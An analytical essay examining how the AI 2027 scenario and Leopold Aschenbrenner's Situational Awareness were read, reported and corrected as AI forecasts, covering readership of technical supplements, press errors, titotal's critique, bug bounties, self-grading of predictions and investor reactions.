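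More recent forecasts have been much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median survey forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. Forecasters were close on two benchmarks of programming and research engineering, but they were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. The large misses in all these examples were underestimates, and Cotra's growth rates were also too low, but the *AI 2027* model overestimated time horizons.

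These results don't show whether models beat panels, because the two forecast different things. Cotra forecast rates of growth over decades, while survey respondents forecast benchmark scores within the year. Both models and panels have forecast the date of AGI, but none of those forecasts has resolved. In late 2025, an average of forecasts on the platforms Metaculus and Manifold gave even odds of AGI by 2030, while the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had given much later median dates.

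A fair test would have modellers and panels forecast the same measurement for the same date, and compare both with a simple extrapolation of the trend. Time horizons would be a good measurement to use because the AI Futures Project's simulations already produce a value for every year. If the simulations were no more accurate than the extrapolation, their extra parameters would have added nothing to the short-run forecast, though they might still help the modellers find inconsistencies in their own beliefs.

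## Who reads the technical appendices

The AI Futures Project reported that in the first few weeks, almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website and 166,000 watched an interview about it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The project didn't report how many visitors opened a supplement, and nobody else seems to have published a figure. Indirect evidence suggests that most people who came across the scenario, and most of those who reviewed it before publication, never looked at the calculations.

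### Visitors, viewers and reviewers

The only public traffic data are rough estimates for the website as a whole. Similarweb (2025), a web traffic company, estimated that the average visit in October 2025 covered 2.29 pages and lasted 2 minutes 45 seconds, long enough to read about 650 words. About 49% of visits ended after one page. The rest must have averaged about 3.5 pages, but those could have included the About page or the list of research rather than a supplement. The average may also combine a few very long visits with many short ones. Similarweb estimated that visits lasted about twice as long as those to the METR and Epoch AI websites, so *AI 2027* held people's attention fairly well by the standards of its field.

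Many people watched a video of the story instead. 80,000 Hours (2025), a nonprofit that gives career advice, counted 8.9 million views of its *AI 2027* video by December 2025. The average view lasted about nine and a half minutes, or 29% of the video. The organisation has no good data on who watches or whether the video changes what they do. It credits the video's success mostly to the topic, the storytelling and the cinematic production, but it also lists "credibility signals", such as citing serious researchers. Viewers could therefore find the story more credible because of research they had not seen.

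The team said that hundreds of people had reviewed the scenario before publication, though some saw only parts of it. Habryka called it the most intense review of any big writing project he had seen. But in the forum debate about titotal's critique, Lifland said that the timelines write-up had taken a small fraction of the team's effort and received far fewer reviews. The team sent it to everyone who got the later drafts of the scenario, but he thought almost none of them looked at it.

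The *AI 2027* team asked a few people to review the timelines forecast, most notably forecasters at FutureSearch, but it mainly wanted their parameter estimates and did not ask about the underlying equations. None of them raised the objections that titotal later made. Someone who learned that hundreds of people had reviewed *AI 2027* could easily have assumed that many had checked the model.

Some critics read the supplements after publication. The AI Futures Project described eleven early commentaries in a roundup, and three of them dealt with a supplement. Steve Newman, who writes about AI, noticed that the takeoff forecast put superintelligence about a hundred years away without AI help but about a year away with it. He argued that a single step that AI couldn't speed up would ruin the estimate. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained doubted that AI would be as useful in real work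 as benchmarks implied. Lifland referred him to the timelines supplement, but he had already seen it and thought it didn't address two of his four main concerns. The third critic was Peter Johnson, the Reddit user who had set the simulation's starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds.

The other eight mostly discussed the story, including whether China would really fall behind and whether Trump's tariffs would slow AI down. The project chose which reactions to include, so this is not a survey. Lifland, however, was later surprised by how much of the best criticism concerned the timelines model, and wished that more critics had examined the scenario and the takeoff forecast. Another participant in the debate replied that the work stood out because of its early date.

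### The footnote about 2027

Kokotajlo explained in the scenario's first footnote that his median had moved to 2028, though 2027 was still his most likely year. He also mentioned this on a forum, on Twitter and in an interview with Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*. He later said he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of the difference.

The title made the footnote less effective. Lifland told Daniel Filan (2026) in the AXRP interview that the title was one reason people focused on the date more than the team had anticipated, and that some were annoyed to find that 2027 wasn't the team's median. For a while, Kokotajlo had preferred the title "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which would have given people who read only the title no date to remember. Lifland still thinks many readers moved in the right direction, because they came to believe that AGI could arrive soon. That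 seems fair for readers who concluded that 2027 was possible, but not for those who thought the team was confidently predicting it.

The press had trouble with the same distinction when covering the team's new model. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed three kinds of mistake in recent articles.

| Mistake | Outlets |
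|---|---|
| Implying that the team had been confident of a milestone in 2027 | *Guardian*, *Inc.*, *Daily Mirror* |
| Comparing the team's old most likely year with newer figures based on medians | *Guardian*, *Independent*, *Washington Post*, *Daily Mirror* |
| Presenting results from Lifland's parameters as Kokotajlo's view | *Guardian*, *Independent*, *Washington Post*, *Daily Mirror* |

Comparing a mode (the most likely year) with a median can make a forecaster seem to have changed his mind much more than he did. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 when *AI 2027* came out and January 2035 when the correction appeared, a delay of about three and a half years. Comparing the later date with the year in the title would give about eight years. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. The most likely year changed even less, and Lifland told Filan that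 it was still around 2028 or 2029 for both of them.

The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame, since it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. But journalists also mistook Lifland's results for Kokotajlo's, even though the model's website stated at the top left that the dates shown used Lifland's parameters. Lifland thinks they made this mistake because Kokotajlo is better known. The team changed the website to show Kokotajlo's results first, so journalists who don't read the explanation will now usually attribute the results correctly.

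The team had less success with the articles. It reported in the comments on a forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* that it had written to each publication's contact address. Only one publication replied, and it denied any mistake in its article.

### A graph that the model did not produce

Even people who compared the forecast with new data could be misled, because the team had given them the wrong curve. In a note on why it expected a superhuman coder in early 2027, the team included a graph of METR's time horizons with a steeply rising curve. Alexander later shared a version of the graph on his blog as *AI 2027*'s prediction. Kokotajlo shared one on Twitter and wrote that a new AI system's result was consistent with the forecast, but that it was much too early to tell.

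titotal looked for the curve in the published code and couldn't find it. When he asked, Lifland confirmed that the timelines model had not produced it and that the team had meant it only to give a rough sense of the forecast. According to the caption, each doubling of the time horizon was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. The graph on the website also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

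The graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two earliest systems in METR's data. The team told titotal that these systems' time horizons were too short to mean anything. He pointed out that the graph omitted GPT-3, with a time horizon of two seconds, but kept GPT-3.5, with one of eight seconds, and that the curve fitted less well with the missing points included. A later version of the graph restored both systems, but it showed 50% time horizons, while the timelines model forecasts 80% time horizons.

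Lifland then plotted the curve beside simulation runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story. He agreed that the curve was not representative of them, and he and Kokotajlo apologised. Until then, anyone who saw a new AI system land on the curve could reasonably have thought that the model was doing well, although that was weak evidence for it. Reading the supplement carefully would not have settled the matter, and titotal had to check the code and write to the team.

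### References that few people open

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum accused the team of repeatedly citing research that doesn't support its claims. The main example was a passage about iterated distillation and amplification, a method in which an AI solves a hard problem by splitting it into easier parts, and developers then train a model to give the combined answer directly. The story says there had already been "minor successes" in self-improvement for general intelligence, and links to a paper on the method. But the paper's experiments covered only five simple algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and its authors left real-world problems to future work.

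The critic is right that these experiments aren't evidence of self-improvement in general intelligence. But the same passage in the story says that early versions worked on maths and coding problems with clear answers, and it places success on more subjective work in 2027. No paper could have proved that in 2025. Only one other person commented on the post. They guessed that the team was clumsily trying to say that a better version of the paper would exist by 2027, but still thought it poor practice to link to papers that don't support a claim. The post says the team makes similar mistakes throughout *AI 2027*, but one worked example can't establish that.

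In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020), Tiziano Piccardi and three colleagues recorded how readers of English Wikipedia used its references over a month. Readers clicked on a reference in only 0.29% of page views (0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on phones). They clicked more often when an article was short or of lower quality, which suggests that they were usually looking for something the article lacked rather than checking what it said.

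If visitors to *AI 2027* had opened its supplements at the Wikipedia rate, a million visits would have produced about 2,900 readers. The true number may be much higher, since many visitors were already interested in AI and the supplements were on the same website. It may also be lower, since the story was long and its notes already answered many questions.

Even professional researchers don't always examine the model behind a scenario. *Of Sailors and Divers*, a 2018 study by Lukas Braunreiter and Yann Blumer, looked at how researchers use energy scenarios made by other people. It calls some of them "sailors" because they use a scenario's results to put their own work in context or to justify it, without examining the model that produced them. "Divers" go further into the scenario study for data and assumptions. Many sailors presumably have the training to check a model, so they skip it more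 because they don't need it than because it is hard to understand. A journalist or official who wants a date for AGI similarly needs only the scenario's result.

Supplements can also make a scenario more credible to people who don't read them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander reasonably directed readers with questions to the FAQ and the supplements. But Lifland says that Alexander and others sometimes cited the length of the supplementary research as a reason to take the scenario seriously, and he accepts that people could have read too much into this. The length shows that the team worked hard, but not how much of the work went into the timelines model or how much of that model came from guesses.

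Lifland hadn't thought to put a prominent warning in the timelines supplement about its guesses, perhaps because he assumed everyone knew that any AGI forecast depends on them. When a critic suggested one, he hesitated because he feared that readers outside his community would dismiss the forecast as useless. Both reactions are understandable, but readers who don't already know how such forecasts work need the warning most.

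### Whether a few careful readers are enough

Defenders of publishing the model can reply that most people don't need to read it. Even 2,900 readers would be a large audience for a technical document, and a single reader with the right skills can find a mistake and tell everyone else. *AI 2027* supports the part about finding mistakes. Johnson found problems within weeks, and titotal followed with a much longer critique. Hundreds of people had commented on drafts, but they had not given the team the same help with the model.

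There is no sign that many viewers of the 80,000 Hours video heard about the faults in the model. titotal published his critique on his blog and on forums whose users already followed AI closely. The video came out after the critique and still drew millions of views, though some commenters called it too speculative. By contrast, when Thomas Herndon found the spreadsheet error in "Growth in a Time of Debt", newspapers around the world reported it, largely because politicians had relied on the paper. Few newspapers had as strong a reason to report on a growth curve in a supplement.

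Legal scholars and economists have a similar argument about the small print in contracts. Under the informed minority hypothesis, sellers will improve a contract for everybody if enough shoppers read the terms and avoid bad ones. In 2014 Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tested whether such a minority exists by tracking about 48,000 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those spent too little time on it to read much. The researchers doubted that so few readers could put pressure on sellers.

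A forecast needs fewer careful readers than a software contract does, because one good critique can persuade its authors to correct it, whereas one lost sale hardly matters to a software company. But people who have already read a forecast benefit from a correction only if they hear about it, while a shopper benefits from a better contract without knowing that anyone complained. Later visitors to *AI 2027* could see the corrected supplement and the new note about the date, but someone who watched a video in 2025 and never came back would see neither.

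People who do hear about a critique still have to decide whether to believe it. This was easy with the graph, because Lifland agreed with titotal. It is much harder with the growth curve, because the two still disagree and a non-specialist can't tell who is right by reading the code. She may trust whichever of them seems more expert, much as she would have judged the forecast without any supplements.

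## How AI 2027 and Situational Awareness were received as forecasts

Few readers can check a growth curve, so most have to trust something else. People who reacted publicly to *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* often indicated whether they relied on the numbers, the authors' track records or the story. These remarks are imperfect evidence, because a chart can impress a columnist who never mentions it, but they show which parts of the two works people thought worth repeating.

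### News coverage of AI 2027

Kevin Roose's *New York Times* report on AI 2027, one of the first, also appeared in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Roose called the scenario "rigorously researched science fiction". To explain why anyone should take it seriously, he mostly described the people behind it. Kokotajlo had written detailed internal reports about the race for AGI while at OpenAI, and a number of his 2021 predictions "proved prescient". Lifland had a record of forecasting world events accurately. Roose wrote that the group had spent nearly a year honing hundreds of predictions, but he didn't mention a simulation or any supplements. The closest he came to explaining the method was describing a whiteboard on which Kokotajlo wrote the abbreviations of four milestones, from superhuman coder to superintelligence.

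Roose wrote that the authors expected AI to surpass human intelligence in the next two to three years. Kokotajlo told him that AIs would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", although his own median had moved to 2028. The article didn't mention the much wider spread of dates from the timelines model.

Roose already agreed that powerful AI was coming soon, so the scenario may not have changed his mind much. He doubted that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills needed for general intelligence, and he was wary of forecasts that assume smooth, exponential progress. The story alone was enough to make him suspicious of the growth curve, which titotal also objected to after later studying the code.

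Other writers responded to the story or the website's design. On his podcast, Interesting Times, the columnist Ross Douthat told Kokotajlo that he had read the report "pretty quickly", spent about two hours thinking "pretty dark thoughts", and then set it aside to attend to his job and his children. The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* introduced the forecast as "scary and vivid". UCSF NeuroAI Lab's short post *Radically unpredictable times* (2025) commented only on the website's design, which it called "amazing".

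Some writers relied on the authors' expertise. The NESS's *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026) presented the story as a paper by "a group of AI experts". In July 2026 the Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin wrote that Kokotajlo's warnings carried special weight because he knew the industry from the inside. It also correctly reported that 2027 had been the most likely single year and that the median estimates were later, so at least one journalist had noticed the clarification the team added to its front page.

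The AI Futures Project had invited readers to trust its authors' track records. Scott Alexander introduced the scenario on Astral Codex Ten by praising Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, which he thought could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". On its front page, the project says the scenario drew on trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. Of these, only the trend extrapolations correspond to the timelines model.

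A good forecasting record is evidence, and often better evidence than a simulation full of guesses. But the 2021 essay is one forecast, and people noticed it largely because it had done well. It also covered years when AI was still far from automating its own research, so its success is weak evidence of how fast progress will be once that begins. In June 2026, Kokotajlo evaluated the essay himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. An outside judge scoring a list of predictions fixed in advance would have provided a stronger test.

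### What American officials took from it

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read the scenario. In May 2025 he told Douthat that he had read the paper by an earlier guest on the podcast, evidently Kokotajlo, and that he was worried. He didn't name the paper, so later accounts differ. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian article based on a *Guardian* report, says he appeared to refer to *AI 2027*. The Croatian article *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, published by tportal and drawing on the *Washington Post*, says he acknowledged reading it.

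By August 2026, Rodriguez and Cox were introducing AI 2027 for 80,000 Hours as a scenario "read by millions, including US Vice President Vance". There is good evidence that Vance read it, but the evidence for millions of readers is weaker, because the public figures count website visits and video views, and most visits were short.

In the interview, Vance discussed the AI arms race between the United States and China, which is part of the plot of *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some forum users concluded that the scenario had failed to persuade him. Others thought it remarkable that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. American officials had worried about technological competition with China for over a decade, so his answer doesn't show that *AI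 2027* changed his views. Nothing in it suggests he relied on the timelines model either.

No statement about the scenario by a member of Congress seems to have become nearly as well known, which is a reason to be cautious about general claims that it was influential in Washington.

### Experts who recommended or rejected it

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, reviewed AI 2027 and publicly recommended it. He wrote that "nobody has a crystal ball" but that this kind of writing could help people notice important questions and see the potential impact of emerging risks. He was recommending the exercise, so citing him in support of its predicted date overstates his endorsement.

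Apparently, it was common to think AI 2027's forecast was wrong but worth reading. Lifland says on AXRP that the response was about as large as his 90th-percentile expectation and mostly positive, and some of the praise came from people who held this view. They didn't value the forecast for its date, so they are poor examples of unearned authority.

Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told Roose that he was "all for projections and forecasts", but that AI 2027 did not seem "grounded in scientific evidence". Roose didn't report which parts of the evidence Farhadi had examined.

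Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of claims that AGI is near, called AI 2027 a "work of fiction", according to the *Guardian*. A commenter on titotal's critique pointed out that the team had sent Marcus the full draft and drafts of the forecasts, but added that reviewers like him may have read only parts of them. Either way, the models didn't make the story look like science to him. Critics worry mainly about readers who know less than Marcus and have weaker opinions.

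Max Harms of MIRI compared the forecast with prediction markets. He found that Lifland's timeline was faster than the markets', but not radically so, and that traders were less confident that superintelligence would follow immediately. The check was sensible, and most readers could repeat it without opening the code, but its value is limited because traders see the same arguments and graphs as the forecasters.

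A few sceptics made bets with the AI Futures Project, which show their disagreement more precisely than a review can. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2028. Lifland's median forecast for that milestone was 2030, so even by Lifland's estimate Basch was more likely to win. Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. He would win $100 if he was right and lose $800 if he was wrong, so the bet made sense only if he thought the new scenario had less than about an 11% chance of matching the old one's accuracy. He evidently did not think a good record or a year of extra modelling made the new forecast reliable.

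### AI as Normal Technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then at Princeton, offered the best-known alternative in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, also published in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because companies, workers and laws were slow to adapt. On this view, an AI that does extremely well on coding tests would still change most of the world slowly.

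Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor did not write "AI as Normal Technology" as a reply to *AI 2027*, though many people read the two works as rivals. The works disagreed about how technology affects society, so correcting the time-horizon model would not have settled the dispute. But Narayanan and Kapoor had also criticised numerical forecasts directly, arguing in 2024 that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI were too unreliable to guide policy because forecasters had no comparable past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. The economist Robert Pindyck had objected to climate models on similar grounds.

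In 2025 the AI Futures Project published a reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, and later a post on the common ground between the two camps. Writers from both agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks before long, but accepted that strong AGI might not arrive this decade. They also agreed that nobody had solved how to align AI with human goals, that companies should be more transparent, and that governments needed people able to follow the technology.

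Readers can agree with any of these points without accepting the timelines model. A government could act on the policy recommendations whether the right date was 2027 or 2045, which supports titotal's preference for plans that work under a wide range of forecasts. The statement didn't settle the question the model was built to answer, and the two camps still had very different expectations about speed.

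### How people repeated Aschenbrenner's count

Aschenbrenner presented his argument as an extrapolation of trends rather than a story. He wrote in *Situational Awareness* that believing AI could do an AI researcher's work by 2027 did not require belief in science fiction, only "believing in straight lines on a graph". On the day the essays came out, he used the same phrase in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the computing power used for the largest AI systems had grown steadily for almost a decade, and people only had to "play that forward".

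Researchers can estimate how much computing power a company used to train a model. Algorithmic progress is harder to measure because it depends on the task. Gains from "unhobbling", or changes that let a model make better use of its existing abilities, are the hardest to measure, and Aschenbrenner acknowledged that they were difficult to put on the same scale. Still, one of the best-known charts in Situational Awareness shows a line of rising effective compute beside labels such as "preschooler" and "smart high schooler", which can easily lead readers to think that the school levels were measured too.

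Summaries of *Situational Awareness* usually kept the outline of its argument and dropped the arithmetic. The Insider's *«Нострадамус ИИ» потерял две трети фонда за месяц*, a Russian article from July 2026, reports Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that AI abilities grow almost linearly with computing power, better algorithms and better ways of using the models, so the next jump would match the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The summary is fair, but it omits the factors of 100, which readers could have checked more directly than a comparison between generations of models.

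Several critics disputed what the count implied. Three weeks after the essay appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI Scaling Myths*, which attacked the general argument that more computing power would lead to AGI. They pointed out that the known scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, and that no law describes which new abilities will appear as that prediction improves. They also expected companies to have trouble finding enough good training data. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder thought Aschenbrenner had underestimated the limits on energy and data.

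These objections concern the step from effective compute to new abilities and whether the trends could continue, not the arithmetic. Critics could raise them within weeks and without downloading anything.

### Policymakers and investors

Roose wrote in 2025 that *Situational Awareness* "was widely read in policy circles". Mint's *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner?* calls it "required reading across Silicon Valley", and The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* says it gained traction among policymakers in Washington. All three may be right, but none gives a figure or names an official who changed a decision because of *Situational Awareness*.

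Ivanka Trump recommended *Situational Awareness* in a post that repeated its prediction of AGI by 2027 but didn't discuss its count of orders of magnitude. She held no government office at the time. Salkunrakentaja's *Tähtisijoittaja Leopold Aschenbrenner loi menestyvän AGI-rahaston* (2026) lists her first among the public figures who shared the essay.

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted a government project of that kind by 2027 or 2028. The resemblance suggests that the commissioners may have got the idea from him, but it doesn't show that they did, and it is even weaker evidence that his numbers persuaded them.

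The evidence about investors is better, though not all of it shows that the essay influenced them. Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, raised about $225 million from backers including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. According to Patel's introduction to the interview, all four had already invested by the day the essay came out. They may have read drafts, but the public response to the essay can't have persuaded them to invest.

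Later investors could rely on the fund's returns. The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion* describes people studying the fund's regulatory filings to copy its purchases, and quotes the podcaster Tim Ferriss calling Aschenbrenner the "Nostradamus of AI". A critical commentary from September 2026, Respekt's *Označoval se za proroka umělé inteligence. Ve čtyřiadvaceti přišel o miliardy*, argues that Aschenbrenner founded the fund on the promise of his connections. He had written that he probably knew everyone who could lead an AGI project, personally or through one other person. In all of this, people were relying on Aschenbrenner himself. The count may have helped make his name, but by 2026 few investors needed it as a reason to follow him.

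### How the essay's figures have fared

In a November 2026 *New Yorker* profile of Aschenbrenner, Stephen Witt listed four predictions from *Situational Awareness* and wrote that "all this has occurred" (quoted in Varun, 2026, *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*). The essay predicted that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defence budget by 2027, Chinese spies would target AI companies, traditional software firms would struggle, and AI would do better than people with PhDs at intellectual tasks.

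None of the four predictions is the essay's central claim, and Witt left out the prediction of AGI by 2027. Some of the four are also so vague that they would be hard to prove wrong. For example, AI can beat people with PhDs on an exam and still be unable to do their jobs. The evidence on software firms is mixed, since shares in some of the firms the fund had bet against rose by as much as half in July 2026.

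The essay's more specific projections give a fuller picture.

| Projection in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computing power and algorithms together improve about tenfold a year | Epoch AI's figures imply 10.7-fold |
| AI investment reaches about $500 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027 | Ahead of the projection, if spending already rivals a defence budget of roughly $1 trillion |
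| One company has AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Anthropic was at about $80 billion near the end of the year |
| AI can do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open until the end of 2028 |

The first result is only weak evidence that Aschenbrenner could foresee anything beyond what was in earlier estimates from Epoch, on which he had largely based his own rates. The 10.7-fold figure also comes from Epoch data, cited in Alexander's 2026 review of Cotra's forecast. The match does show that Aschenbrenner chose a good source, and he came closer than Cotra had.

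*Situational Awareness* also projected revenue by simple extrapolation. It assumed that a large technology company such as Google or Microsoft would have AI revenue of $10 billion a year in early 2025, doubling every six months. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* reports that revenue of $1.2 trillion would be 15 times Anthropic's current rate, which implies a current rate of about $80 billion a year. By that measure, the essay's projection was somewhat too early, but much closer than most people would have guessed in 2024.

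The parts of Situational Awareness that events have supported are mostly about money and infrastructure. They make the essay's overall picture more believable, because the investment had to come before the AI it was meant to pay for. But they don't test the essay's prediction that AI will advance from the level of a high-schooler to that of an AI researcher.

The fund's results are no better a test of the essay's claims about AGI. The fund grew to about $45 billion in assets, then lost 67% of its value in July 2026 after AI-related shares fell. Borrowed money magnified both the gains and the losses. As The Free Press notes, Aschenbrenner lost about $35 billion even though he was right that AI was advancing faster than most people expected. Anyone who took the profits as proof of the essay's claims would also have to take the crash as a refutation, and neither inference is sound.

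### The two works compared

*Situational Awareness* had no simulation, yet it seems to have influenced investors at least as much as *AI 2027* influenced anyone. A forecast about AI can therefore gain authority without a formal model. The reactions to *AI 2027* support this, since Roose, Douthat, Vance and Bengio all took it seriously without publicly mentioning its timelines model.

AI 2027's model may still have added to its authority indirectly. Roose didn't cite the supplements, but he called the story rigorously researched, and he might not have if the team had published only the story. Few people repeated Aschenbrenner's multiplication, but many repeated his date and the idea that it followed from a measured trend. Charts and counts could give both works authority as signs that somebody had done the calculations. We can't tell from the public reactions how large this effect was, because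 readers plainly also cared that both lead authors had worked at OpenAI.

Critics made more use of the *AI 2027* model than admirers did. titotal and Peter Johnson could test its code, and they found faults that the team had to answer. *Situational Awareness* had no comparable model to run, so debate about it was limited to the few steps of its argument that readers could see. Publishing a simulation may have exposed *AI 2027* to more detailed criticism without adding much to its appeal. This is roughly what defenders of explicit models would hope for.

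*AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* both had sequels in 2026, and some critics hardly discussed the technical forecasts in them. In July the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* rejects the scenario because it finds such a deal absurd, and says that the "technological mechanism" isn't the main problem. Kokotajlo told the *Washington Post* that a president would one day panic about AI, and that he hoped ideas like Plan A would already be part of public debate, a purpose for which the story matters more than its exact date.

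Aschenbrenner followed *Situational Awareness* with a 167-page letter to investors in November, which contained new numerical forecasts. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold* reports that he expects three years' worth of progress in 2027 and expects Claude to automate 95% of Anthropic's research by November. He also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could together earn over $1 trillion that year.

The Hindustan Times commentary tests the revenue claim with the letter's own figures. The 28 people at Aschenbrenner's fund were spending about $20 million a year on AI, or roughly $700,000 each. If everyone at the three largest funds of a certain type spent three times as much per person, AI companies would earn about $25 billion. That is only 2% of the $1.2 trillion that he thought Anthropic's revenue rate could reach.

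Some investors evidently didn't wait for that kind of check. The letter favoured Sharon, a little-known company that sells computing power, and its shares rose more than 50% within about a week of the letter circulating widely. This is the clearest documented case of people acting on Aschenbrenner's word, although some may have bought only because they expected others to.

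## Whether publishing the model led to corrections

The AI Futures Project expected its timelines model to contain mistakes, so when it released *AI 2027* in April 2025 it advertised bounties for criticism of the model. It paid $500 each to titotal and Peter Johnson, and learned from their criticisms that the median of its time-horizon model should have been more than two years later.

### The corrections of 2025

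Johnson's comments came first, and Lifland says they led him to several problems in the model. Lifland released a revised model in May without announcing it, so people who had seen the dates published in April had no reason to look again. titotal noticed the new version while preparing the critique he published in June, and Lifland apologised for not announcing it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo first answered titotal in a forum comment, saying that his objections weren't strong enough to move their overall median much. They later edited the comment to say that a significant move was plausible. Their full reply came out in December with an apology for the delay. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reported that, with Lifland's inputs, the time-horizon model's median for a superhuman coder had moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of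 2027 had fallen from about 55% to about 30%. Fixing a single bug would have moved the median by nine months, a third of the total. The rest came from other improvements prompted by the two critics, plus a few small ones of the team's own.

At the end of December the team replaced the model. With central inputs, the old model had predicted the superhuman coder in January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the growth curve. The new one predicted it in December 2031. The largest part of this change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The bug explained only half of the gap between the old and new estimates. The AI Futures Project says the other half came from its earlier choice of a more optimistic way to fill in the values between the present and the superhuman coder. On 8 January the team also corrected the December announcement's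 comparison of the two models, which made the new dates slightly later.

Defenders of explicit models can cite this record in their favor. Two strangers found faults that the model's reviewers had missed, and the authors paid them, published how much the faults had affected the results, and built a better model. Lifland and Kokotajlo call such changes normal in a young field and point out that correcting a few inputs also moved the forecast from Tom Davidson's model by about ten years.

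A critic can read the same record as evidence against the model. Within nine months the main date had moved by more than four years, and slower growth in time horizons accounted for only about seven months of that. If the modellers' own choices can move a date that far, the original date contained little information. Publication improved the model, as the defenders say, but the size of the improvement shows that the first version was a weak basis for predicting any particular year.

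The 80% interval that Lifland's time-horizon model gave in April 2025, 2025 to 2039, held up better than the median. December 2031 is well inside that interval, so a reader who had remembered the interval instead of the median would hardly have needed the corrections.

### Grading the scenario

The story also contained dozens of numbers that anyone could compare with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track.

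In the scenario, AI is close to automating all coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months would take about 32, moving that point to December 2027. Superintelligence, which arrives at the end of 2027 in the story, would move to the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo give the same range, but they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, which would push the dates later.

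The result depends on how the grader averages the predictions. Grouping them by category gave between 58% and 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the first method, although the second would have made them look better. Still, they graded their own work and chose the method after they knew the results.

In July the AI Futures Project added a note to the post that the figure was nearer 75% based on newer data, and in August it gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of that rise may come from a change in what the group counted. For the August grading, it dropped some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, and left out the computing power of the leading Chinese company because the group had too little data.

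The team also found clear misses in its August grading. In the scenario's mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and prioritizes computing power, but the team saw no sign of this. OpenBrain also has better security by then than the team thought Anthropic or OpenAI had. The largest numerical error was in how much the public cares about AI. The survey the team had chosen to measure this showed no increase, and the team wondered whether it should have chosen a different one. The survey may have been a poor choice, but forecasters can explain away almost any miss this way.

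These grades apply to the story, whose date came before the published model. They say little about whether the simulation was any good.

### The forecasts of 2026

In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote down what would change his mind. He would move his forecast earlier if time horizons kept growing at their current pace or faster, or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if revenue only doubled. He thought it more likely than not that the benchmark trends would slow within a year or two. A list like this lets readers check whether a forecaster responds to evidence as he said he would, which they can't do if he explains each change only afterwards.

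Three months later, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In December, Kokotajlo had mentioned private information that pointed to somewhat earlier dates, and he expected his next update to go that way, though ideally a forecaster who already knows the direction of his next update would include it in his current forecast.

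The next revision changed the method more than the dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accepted that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs and people disagree about the growth curve. titotal had objected on both points. The update added two other ways to estimate the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it.

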